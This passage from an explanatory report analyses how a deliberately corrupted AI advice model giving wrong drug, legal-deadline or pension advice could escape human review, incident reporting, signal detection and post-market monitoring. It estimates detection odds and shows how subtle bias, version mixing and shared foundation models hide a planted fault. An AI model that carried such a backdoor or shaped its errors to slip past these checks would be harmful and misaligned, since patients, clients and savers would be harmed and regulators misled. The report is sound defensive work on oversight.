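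These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result still suggests that a corrupted model could be harder to detect, because whoever alters a model can also train it to cite a real paper that seems to support the false claim. It also weakens the case for a common remedy, making people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice, but Chanda's physicians had all decided first and still gave up 15 of those 23 correct answers.

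The doctor in the running example is in an even weaker position, because people tend to ask about a drug interaction when they don't know the answer and so have no earlier judgement to defend.

### When the checker has an independent source

Human review works better when the reviewer can check the AI's answer against something else. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to compare a photograph of a filled prescription with a reference image of the correct pill, with an AI's advice on the same screen. When the AI approved a wrong pill, the pharmacists still rejected it 76.7% of the time, or 83.3% if the AI also showed how certain it was. Without any AI, they caught 81.2% of wrong pills, so the bad advice seems to have done little harm. However, each pharmacist saw only two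 such cases, and the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions out of 30 in each group.

A larger trial in lung pathology also supports human review. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. People can therefore catch fairly rare errors when they can see the evidence, in this case the tissue slide.

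For the two drugs, the equivalent of the slide is a separate interaction database in the prescribing system or at the pharmacy. Suppose half of the 70 wrong answers each month lead a doctor to prescribe both drugs, which matches the acceptance rate Choudhury and colleagues found. If pharmacists act on the database's warning 80% of the time, they stop 28 of the 35 prescriptions, and seven patients receive the dangerous combination. The 80% may be optimistic, since pharmacists see many unimportant alerts and get used to dismissing them. If the pharmacy's software instead relies on the same corrupted model, it gives no warning in 70% of cases. About 27 patients then receive the combination, even if pharmacists still act on 80% of the warnings they get.

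A database protects patients only if somebody consults it. The physicians in Pakistan had conventional resources and more than 12 minutes per case, and the errors still lowered their scores. Looking up every answer would use up most of the time the model saves, so professionals tend to check only the answers that look doubtful. This is a reasonable way to catch ordinary errors, many of which look odd, but it works badly against wrong answers that someone has designed to look normal.

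Even successful checks may not expose the model. Each doctor who rejects the wrong answer sees only one mistake, and nobody can connect the cases unless the doctors report them.

### Opponents and judges

In court, unlike in medicine or finance, an opposing lawyer reads each filing, represents a client who gains if it is wrong, and can point out any error to the judge.

This process has exposed many false citations. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, and Charlotin listed 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill. In Britain,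 the barrister Matthew Lee runs a separate tracker. His *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) includes both confirmed and suspected cases.

These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Some entries concern the people who are supposed to do the checking. For example, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

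Opponents in court have good reason to look for false citations, and they can be awarded money for finding them. In one New York appeal, opposing counsel found that a brief cited six non-existent cases, and the appellate papers turned out to contain 23 fake citations (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations.

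These checks still miss many errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Landberg v. City of New York*, where the appeal judges found at least three citations to apparently fictitious cases in a brief, and ten others that misrepresented the law. Neither of the opposing lawyers had raised the problem, and the city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief about her own client. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware lawyer in another case said he had received the filing at the last minute. Lawyers have given lack of time as an excuse in several such cases.

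Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented case by looking it up, but someone has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument. This second kind of error can be far more common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models produced 5,140 numbered citations to legal provisions. Only 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist, while 45.2% pointed to a real one that did not support the claim, so a lookup would have caught about 3% of the bad citations. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right, so some weak models raised the average error rate.

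AI checkers have a similar weakness. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations and asked 14 model configurations to find the errors. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When a citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They often missed these errors because the wrong page discussed the same general topic. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave GPT-5 access to legal search tools, and it still missed about 17% of misrepresented cases. Newer models may do better. Even then, a lawyer who uses one AI product to check another may not have an independent source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in professional legal research systems.

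An opponent who reads the cases can catch subtler errors. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants identified fabricated quotations within five days of the filing. The other side then submitted a corrected brief, but the judge explains that it removed quotation marks and kept inaccurate descriptions of the cases. It still cited one real decision, about spending corporate funds for personal benefit, for a principle about fiduciaries' financial stakes that the decision did not contain. The defendants objected again.

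The law firm's own controls had failed to stop this. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but the lawyer who signed the brief had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court ordered the lawyer who signed to pay $2,500. The opponent caught what the firm's staff missed, probably because it had a motive to doubt the brief and could compare it with the original decisions.

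That advantage shrinks if both sides rely on the same model. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after learning that both were using AI to argue. If opposing firms use products built on the same corrupted foundation model, both may be given the same wrong reading of a precedent, and neither may notice the error.

In the parallel legal example, the defendant's lawyer will probably notice immediately that the claim is late, because lateness may defeat it. But the defendant has no reason to ask where the claimant got the wrong deadline, and the claimant's lawyer may prefer not to say. The court then records a late claim and never learns about the model. To catch the error in time, the claimant's lawyer would have to compare the date with the statute or a separate deadline calendar, which takes a few minutes.

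Much legal advice never reaches an opponent. If a lawyer relies on a model's misreading of a precedent and concludes that the client has no case, the client doesn't sue, and there is no filing to check. A wrong deadline also leaves no filing if the client discovers the mistake before filing and gives up. Deliberate corruption of a legal model would therefore be harder to detect if it discouraged claims than if it produced invented cases.

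### Suitability review in finance

The closest equivalent in finance is suitability review. An adviser must have good reason to believe a recommendation fits the client's aims, finances and tolerance for risk. British advisers usually explain their reasons in a written suitability report for the client, and compliance staff check a selection of files. In the United States, brokers who advise retail customers must also consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, and their firms must supervise the recommendations.

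A reviewer who opened the pension saver's file would find a legitimate fund, correctly stated charges and a risk level that matched the saver's questionnaire. Several funds could suit the same saver, and the reviewer judges whether the recommended one is acceptable. The corrupted model can recommend the most expensive acceptable fund every time and still pass the review.

A bias toward costlier funds becomes visible only when someone counts recommendations across many files. Suppose an honest model would recommend each of two equivalent funds half the time, and the corrupted model recommends the costlier one 70% of the time. A reviewer would need about 40 files for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, using a test that would wrongly flag an honest model no more than one time in 20. If the corrupted model chose the costlier fund only 55% of the time, the reviewer would need more than 600 files.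 In both cases the reviewer has to know how often an honest model would recommend each fund, which is difficult if clients' needs differ.

In a medical experiment that resembles this problem, people were poor at noticing such patterns unaided. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The physicians saw every outcome but still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, yet the ratings were 67.6 and 47.2.

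The disease was imaginary, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the labels against, and trusting the labels was not unreasonable at first. A compliance officer with a spreadsheet would have a large advantage over someone working from memory, but would still have to think of counting recommendations by fund.

A price comparison would reveal the problem in a single file. Whenever the recommended fund costs more than an equivalent, the reviewer could ask what the client gets for the extra half a percentage point. "Active oversight" is a weak answer if the funds are otherwise the same. Compliance staff are at a disadvantage compared with opposing lawyers because they may work for the firm that earns the higher fee.

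### People who rely on the model alone

Many users have no professional to check a chatbot's answer. A pharmacist's database may still protect a patient who asks a chatbot about two prescription drugs, but it may not protect one who adds an over-the-counter medicine at home. A saver who follows a chatbot's recommendation can usually buy an ordinary fund online without anyone assessing whether it is suitable.

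People who represent themselves in court at least face an opponent and a judge. They account for 885 of the US entries in Charlotin's database, compared with 587 that involve lawyers (Vaquill). Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. In the legal twin, such a claimant would have no lawyer to compare the deadline with the statute, and after losing might assume they had misunderstood the rules.

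## Adverse event reports and complaints

If tests, doctors and pharmacists all miss the dangerous answer in the running example, some patients take both drugs and a few are harmed. Regulators then depend on someone to report the harm, through an adverse event report in medicine, a complaint in finance, or a complaint, a judge's referral or a negligence claim in law.

A single report that identified the two drugs involved could be enough to expose a corrupted model, because an investigator would then know what to ask it. Someone who knew the correct answer and asked six times would have a 99.9% chance of getting the wrong one at least once. But few harms lead to a report that specific.

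### From a harmed patient to the FDA

Suppose a patient takes both drugs, becomes seriously ill and goes to hospital. The hospital team finds the two drugs on the medication list, stops one and treats the patient. They will probably record a drug reaction or a prescribing error, because the notes won't mention a model unless the prescribing doctor wrote down that one had approved the combination. Any report filed at this stage is likely to be about the drugs. Experts already know about the interaction, so drug regulators learn nothing new from the report.

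For the case to become a device report, somebody has to connect the illness with the model's answer. If the model is a medical device, its manufacturer then has a legal duty. The federal rule, published online in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives the manufacturer 30 calendar days from when it receives information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" one of two things:

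- the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury; or
- the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

The limit falls to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA makes a written request for such reports.

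The threshold as written is low. The manufacturer doesn't need proof, and the second condition covers near misses, so a wrong answer that a doctor noticed before prescribing could also lead to a report. But the manufacturer judges whether the event qualifies, and FDA's *Attachment C Summary MDR Reporting Requirements* explains that a health professional's statement does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to report. A company that warns users to expect occasional mistakes might also argue that one wrong answer is not a malfunction.

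Importers and "device user facilities", such as hospitals, must report some events too. Individual health professionals, patients and consumers report voluntarily, according to FDA's *Data Mining at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health*. A family doctor who followed the wrong answer in an ordinary office therefore has no duty under the device rules to tell anyone.

The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The rule treats anything the manufacturer could learn by testing the device as information it already has. This duty helps the regulator if an outsider or a rogue employee corrupted the model, because an honest company would find the fault by rerunning the question several times. But if the company itself corrupted the model, it would be investigating its own misconduct and could blame a random hallucination or the doctor's wording.

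The developer has none of these duties if the software falls outside device law, as a general chatbot or a drug interaction checker for professionals may.

### European deadlines and the AI Act

EU device law sets shorter deadlines, which *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists as 2 calendar days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

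The EU's AI Act will also require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the postponed rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

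The postponed duty would add little in the three examples. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves most medical device injuries to device law. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but the Act's list does not include ordinary pension recommendations or a law firm's advice on deadlines.

A change in who receives the reports may matter more for a corrupted foundation model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and will receive serious-incident reports about them. Reports about a developer's own health chatbot would therefore go to the AI Office, while reports about a hospital product that another company built on the same model would normally go to a national authority. Officials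 would have to compare the two sets of reports to see the common cause.

### How many reports the running example would produce

The table follows a month of dangerous answers to the regulator. All the percentages are assumptions.

| Step | Share | Number per month |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a dangerous answer | – | 70 |
| The doctor follows it and the patient takes both drugs | 50% | 35 |
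| The patient suffers serious harm | 5% | 1.75 |
| Somebody links the harm to the model's answer | 10% | 0.175 |
| The regulator receives a report | 10% | 0.0175 |

At 0.0175 reports a month, the regulator would receive one report every 57 months on average. In that time the model would give about 4,000 dangerous answers and seriously harm about 100 patients. The chance of at least one report in the first year is about 19%.

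If people reported every harm that they had linked to the model, the regulator would receive about two reports a year. It would receive the same number if people linked every harm to the model but reported only 10% of them. A government can make reporting compulsory, but doctors would not report harms that they had not linked to the model.

The calculation leaves out the pharmacist's check. If a pharmacist with a separate interaction database cuts the number of patients who take both drugs from 35 to seven a month, as in the earlier calculation, the expected wait for a report grows to almost 24 years. Patients are much safer, but the fault stays in place longer. Reports of near misses could make up for this delay. The pharmacists would stop 28 prescriptions a month, and if 1% of those led to a report that named the model, the regulator would receive one about every three and a half months.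 Regulators looking for hidden faults may therefore do better to encourage reports of rejected advice than to wait for injuries.

### Under-reporting

Studies of ordinary medical harm suggest that a 10% reporting rate is not too pessimistic. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department looked for known cases of patient harm in the hospitals' own records. The hospitals had missed 49% of them, down from the 86% that the inspector general found in 2012, according to TechTarget. Staff often had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice.

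Many of the events that hospitals did capture never reached an outside authority. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, outside reporting rules covered 15 of 94 captured events. Hospitals reported five of those 15 and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. If these 12 reports are typical, about one in 15 of all harms, captured or not, reached an outside authority. These reports did not require anyone to trace the harm to a computer's answer, as reports about an AI model would.

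A legal duty to report may change little if staff don't know about it or don't recognise which events it covers. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined the records of 500 patients at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec. They found 302 serious adverse events linked to medicines and no sign that staff had reported any of them to Health Canada. Canada had made such reports compulsory for hospitals in December 2019, halfway through the study period. An internal registry listed 76 reports from about 32,000 hospital stays after the law changed. If serious events were as common in those stays as in the sample, the hospital reported around 0.4% of them.

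Doctors who follow a corrupted model's advice have another reason not to report an error, because they would have to admit that they relied on the answer without checking it.

Manufacturers can also delay reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports that device manufacturers sent to the FDA between 2019 and 2022. The manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days of learning of the event and 9.1% after more than 180 days. Almost one report in six had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a single company can delay much of the information. The researchers could not tell why companies reported late.

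### What reports on AI devices contain

The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and keeps them in a public database called MAUDE. Very few of them concern AI.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to just 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Their table supports a lower figure, because the four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. A system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose together account for 63% of the reports.

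These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may be more diligent about reporting, and that MAUDE does not record how often people use a device. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. A corrupted model with no reports would look the same as nearly every other AI device in the database.

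The reports often lack details that an investigator would need. All 943 omitted the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. In some cases the manufacturer tried to find out more and failed. According to one report on the glucose app, the user refused to troubleshoot with the company's staff.

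The labels are also unreliable. The manufacturers classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, but some of these were users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The database lists both reported deaths as device deaths, although the descriptions give no sign that the device contributed to either. In another case, a heart scan analysis gave a hospital patient a false negative, which the maker later attributed to a human analyst. These corrections were probably honest, but a company that had corrupted its own model could offer the same explanation, and Babic and colleagues found little oversight that would test it.

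They also point out that a single report can't reveal some errors. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the device malfunctioned. The error becomes visible only across many patients. The same is true of a model that gives the wrong drug advice 70% of the time.

Two studies compared reports with recalls, in which a company corrects a product or removes it from sale. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, including 43 that companies had recalled. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries.

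| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and the European notices | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices that appeared in either source were much more likely to be recalled, so reports are informative where they exist. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, though Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer name and may have missed some reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for an overlapping set of 691 devices, in which 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event reports.

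Companies evidently found many of these faults in other ways, presumably through their own testing and customer support. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list were for faults such as reversed images, wrong dose calculations and a scanner that crashed, which an engineer could reproduce once somebody had noticed them. These methods can help find faults that the manufacturer wants to find, but they offer little protection if the manufacturer planted the fault. Few of the devices in these studies resemble a chatbot that gives advice in free text.

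### Searching reports for a cluster

With two million reports a year, officials cannot rely on reading alone to spot patterns. The FDA also uses disproportionality analysis, which compares the number of reports that link a product to a type of event with the number expected.

The basic measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the share of one product's reports that concern a particular event by the same share for other products. Suppose a corrupted advice product has 20 reports, three of them about a missed drug interaction, while similar products have 10,000 reports, 200 of them about missed interactions. The shares are 15% and 2%, so the PRR is 7.5.

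| | Missed interaction | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted product | a = 3 | b = 17 | 20 |
| Similar products | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | 10,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (3 / 20) / (200 / 10,000) = 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5

The share of reports that describe missed interactions is therefore 7.5 times as high for this product as for the others. Analysts often apply the thresholds that *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium* uses for a drug: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which helps to rule out chance. The chi-squared value here is about 17, and the product meets all three thresholds. The method doesn't require the number of people who use the product, so it suits a database that lacks this information.

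At the rate in the running example, however, three reports would take about 14 years to arrive. Even then, the cluster would show up only if the reports had the right labels.

The first label is the topic. Ren and colleagues sorted device problems into standard categories such as "output", "usage" and "computer software", which describe how a device failed but not the subject of its advice. If 18 of the corrupted product's 20 reports had the label "incorrect output", and so did 9,000 of the 10,000 reports on similar products, the PRR would be exactly 1. The calculation would no longer detect the three reports about the drugs, though they would still be in the database.

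Analysts also need to know which version of the model each report concerns. Suppose the 20 reports concern a version released this year, and earlier, uncorrupted versions had 380 reports, eight of them about missed interactions. If the database combines all the versions, 11 of 400 reports concern missed interactions, and the PRR falls to about 1.4, below the usual threshold. A software version number may not be enough, because a company can change the foundation model behind a product while keeping the product's name. If three hospital apps run on the same corrupted model and each receives one report, no app reaches the minimum of three reports.

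The choice of comparison group can also hide or reveal a signal. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* retrospectively analysed Australian reports on pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, and found a signal for pain in the third quarter of 2014, three years before the product left the Australian market. The signal was stable in a comparison with hernia mesh, the most similar device, but unstable in a comparison with all other devices. For AI advice, the natural comparison is with other AI products, but if many of those run on the same corrupted foundation model, they will have the same excess of missed interactions and the PRR will move towards 1. Analysts would need to group products by foundation model, which requires deployers to disclose the models they use.

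The mesh researchers extracted the type of harm from the free text of the reports. A current language model could probably extract the topic of a wrong answer in the same way, but it could not recover a model version that nobody wrote down. A useful report would include the version, the time, and a copy of the question and answer. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit summaries of certain malfunctions instead of individual reports, which makes such detail less likely. Ren and colleagues classed 552 of the 903 AI devices they studied as eligible for summary reporting.

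In 2026 the FDA began merging its separate databases into one Adverse Event Monitoring System. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) describes near real-time data and better analytics, with device reports due to join those on drugs and vaccines by the end of May. A combined database could help in the running example, since the harm may be reported as a drug reaction. An analyst could search for reactions to the two drugs and check whether any reports mention an AI product, but this would work only if someone had included that detail.

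A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* warns that a high PRR alone is not enough to support regulatory action, and that inconsistent coding can distort the result. For a suspected corrupted model, a high PRR on a topic would be a good reason to test the model on that topic.

### Complaints about financial advice

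A British customer complains first to the firm, which generally has eight weeks to give a final response. A customer who is still unhappy can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order the firm to pay compensation. Firms also regularly report their complaint figures to the FCA. In the United States, brokers send FINRA quarterly summaries of written complaints, and many disputes go to arbitration. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database sorts complaints by company, product and issue, but it mainly covers products such as credit cards and mortgages, not investment advice.

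An ombudsman who hears complaints about many firms is better placed than any single firm to notice that the same expensive fund keeps coming up. In the pension twin, though, hardly anyone would complain. The extra charge is about £500 in the first year on a pot of £100,000, and the fund deducts it before the saver sees the return. Savers tend to complain when a fund loses money, but a fall in the market would affect both funds in much the same way. The medical calculation assumed that people link one harm in ten to the advice, but pension savers would not notice most of the harm in the first place.

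By the time the saver has lost the full £24,000, it may also be too late to complain. The ombudsman usually accepts complaints made within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when the customer knew, or should have known, that they had reason to complain. A firm could argue that the customer should have known because the charge appeared on every annual statement. If the saver complains in time, the ombudsman will consider whether that recommendation was fair to that person and, like a suitability reviewer, will probably find nothing wrong. If the model steered 1,000 people to the costlier fund in a year, they would eventually lose about £24 million in total, and perhaps no complaint would mention the model.

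### Clients, courts and the solicitors' regulator

A missed legal deadline is much harder to overlook, and the lawyer can usually work out where the wrong date came from.

Suppose, again with assumed figures, that the legal model gives 70 wrong deadlines a month and lawyers rely on half of them. Many would file early anyway, but in 20% of these 35 cases the lawyer uses the extra month and the claim fails, so seven claims are lost each month. If the lawyer traces the date to the model in half of the lost claims, and 10% of those lead to a report that names the model, there will be about one report every three months. This is nearly 20 times as often as in the medical example.

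The report might not go to the regulator. An unhappy client in England and Wales complains to the firm and then to the Legal Ombudsman, which deals with poor service. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) deals with misconduct. A client who has lost a valid claim may also sue the firm for negligence. The firm's insurer usually handles a single missed deadline, and the parties often settle in private. An insurer that covers hundreds of firms could therefore be the first to see the same wrong date in several claims. It would have a financial interest in finding the cause, but to do so it would have to record which AI product each firm had used.

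The SRA received only 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, and its investigations cover inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026) states that senior judges had reported potential breaches and that some solicitors had reported themselves. Pinsent Masons, for example, reported itself over misleading letters to a court, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*.

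Judges are a valuable source of reports because, unlike doctors, they have no mistake of their own to hide. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case about false citations, the High Court said it would likely be appropriate to refer a lawyer who puts such citations before a court to the regulator. A judge would not normally make such a referral over a wrong deadline, because the judge sees only a late claim.

The warning notice makes solicitors responsible for everything they submit, and states that relying on an AI's output would not be a suitable defence. This works well for ordinary errors because it gives lawyers a strong reason to check, but it also focuses the inquiry on the lawyer's conduct. If five solicitors missed deadlines after using the same corrupted model, the SRA could treat them as five cases of poor supervision without asking whether the dates came from one source. It could avoid this with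 little effort by asking for the product, the version and a copy of the answer in every AI-related report.

In the SRA's September newsletter, its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said the regulator needed to "shift away from a reactive, enforcement-led model" (SRA, 2026). She was responding to a review of the SRA's handling of events at PM Law Group before it stepped in at the firm in February 2026, not to AI. Her criticism also applies to AI-related reports, because they reach the SRA only after a judge, a solicitor or somebody else has noticed a problem. To find a wrong deadline before a client loses a claim, a regulator would need monitoring that does not depend on reports.

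## Post-market surveillance of outputs and outcomes

Post-market surveillance means systematically collecting evidence about a product's safety and performance after it goes on sale. Unlike a complaints system, it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a mistake. Regulators can monitor an AI adviser's outputs (the answers it gives) or its outcomes (what happens to the people it advises). Most current proposals for AI concern outputs, but drug regulators have long experience monitoring outcomes.

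### The FDA's options for watching outputs

In its discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA describes three possible parts of a monitoring programme. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists them as follows:

- periodic re-benchmarking, which repeats the benchmark tests and compares the scores with thresholds chosen in advance;
- periodic review by clinicians of a sample of real questions and answers;
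- monitoring for drift caused by changes in the users, the data or parts of the underlying model.

Drift monitoring is the least useful of these methods for detecting a fault present from the start, because it compares the model with its own past behaviour and would find no change.

A later update to the foundation model could also introduce the fault, and analysts could then compare the new answers with sound advice from before the update. But if the model makes ordinary errors in 1% of its answers, the corrupted ones raise the overall error rate only to about 1.007%. Even with perfect marking, analysts would need about 32 million answers from each period to detect the rise reliably, and the product gives one million a month. If they tracked each topic separately, they would see the error rate on the two drugs jump from about 1% to about 70%, and a dozen answers would be enough to detect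 it.

Repeating a benchmark has a similar weakness, since a model that passed with the fault in place will usually pass again. New questions would help. If testers wrote a new set every quarter, each as large as the five sets that Alber and colleagues used, there would be about a 93% chance of at least one question on the two drugs over a year. Someone would still have to read the wrong answers instead of relying on the score.

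Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists reliability among ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover. Testers would check it by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the information. These checks would help detect a fault that appears in only 70% of answers, but only if the test set includes a question that triggers it.

Unlike any test, a review of real answers lets clinicians read what the model has already told its users. The model can't behave better because it recognizes a test, and the users themselves supply whatever detail brings out the wrong advice. But reviewers would need to read about 71,000 random answers for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once, as calculated earlier. A manufacturer that paid clinicians to read 500 answers a month would have about a 22% chance of catching it in the first year.

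The clinicians could do much better by concentrating on a risky subject, such as drug interactions. If 2% of all answers concern drug interactions and they sample only those, they would need to read about 1,400 answers, which would take roughly three months at the same pace. They could do this without suspecting any particular pair of drugs.

### Supervision by other AI systems

According to Innolitics, the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. An AI supervisor could read all one million answers a month, which no human team could do.

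Suppose it flags 60% of the dangerous answers, the same catch rate assumed for human reviewers, and 2% of all other answers. Each month it would flag 42 dangerous answers and about 20,000 others, some of them real errors and some false alarms. Nobody could investigate them all, but a program could sort them by topic. About 43 of the 100 answers about the two drugs would be flagged, compared with two in 100 on a typical topic. Some other topics would also stand out, because ordinary errors cluster in subjects where a model is less accurate. Reviewers could then ask the model a few direct questions on each topic that stood out.

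This works only if the topics are narrow. If the program put all 20,000 answers about drug interactions into one category, the supervisor would flag about 440 instead of the usual 400, and an analyst could easily dismiss the difference.

The 60% catch rate is the most doubtful assumption, because GPT-4 was poor at recognizing malicious answers in Yang and colleagues' test. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a supervisor that consults an interaction database needn't rely on its own judgement. But a supervisor built on the same corrupted foundation model might approve every wrong answer. Innolitics reports that, under the FDA's ideas for benchmarking, the experts who judge answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, even when the expert is a language model. The FDA should apply the same safeguard to monitoring after sale.

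Innolitics, which helps companies bring AI devices to market, has been promoting its own version of automated monitoring since 2024. Every night, an AI model would generate test cases suited to a particular hospital, and a program would compare the device's answers with the expected ones. Innolitics presented this partly as a way to detect when a cloud supplier changes the device's model without telling anyone, and it would do that well. It would catch a fault present from the start only if the generated cases happened to include the two drugs and the expected answers came from an uncorrupted source.

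### Lighter testing in exchange for more monitoring

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA acknowledges in the paper that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The agency therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of a model in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that companies would save money while the FDA received more evidence.

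This argument is reasonable for ordinary errors. If a model has been corrupted, benchmark tests would probably miss the fault, so the FDA would lose little by relaxing them. But monitoring that only repeated those benchmarks and looked for drift would add little protection. For this fault, relaxing the tests in exchange for monitoring makes sense only if the monitoring includes targeted review of real answers or evidence about patients.

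None of this is policy yet. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA had received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. The FDA appears not to have issued draft guidance by early December. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many people had expected draft guidance instead of a discussion paper, and that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

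The FDA could agree on monitoring plans with individual manufacturers before it settles a general policy. It took a similar approach to "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device. The FDA accepted the first of these in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful because the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Current quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again after release when its design changes, but a fault present at launch involves no such change. The FDA has suggested that evidence gathered after sale could fill gaps in the evidence gathered before, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept that in practice.

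### Linking advice to what happened next

A regulator that watches outcomes can find harm without knowing which answers are wrong. The FDA's main system for monitoring the outcomes of medicines is Sentinel. In 2007 Congress ordered the agency to build such a system, and the full version began operating in 2016.

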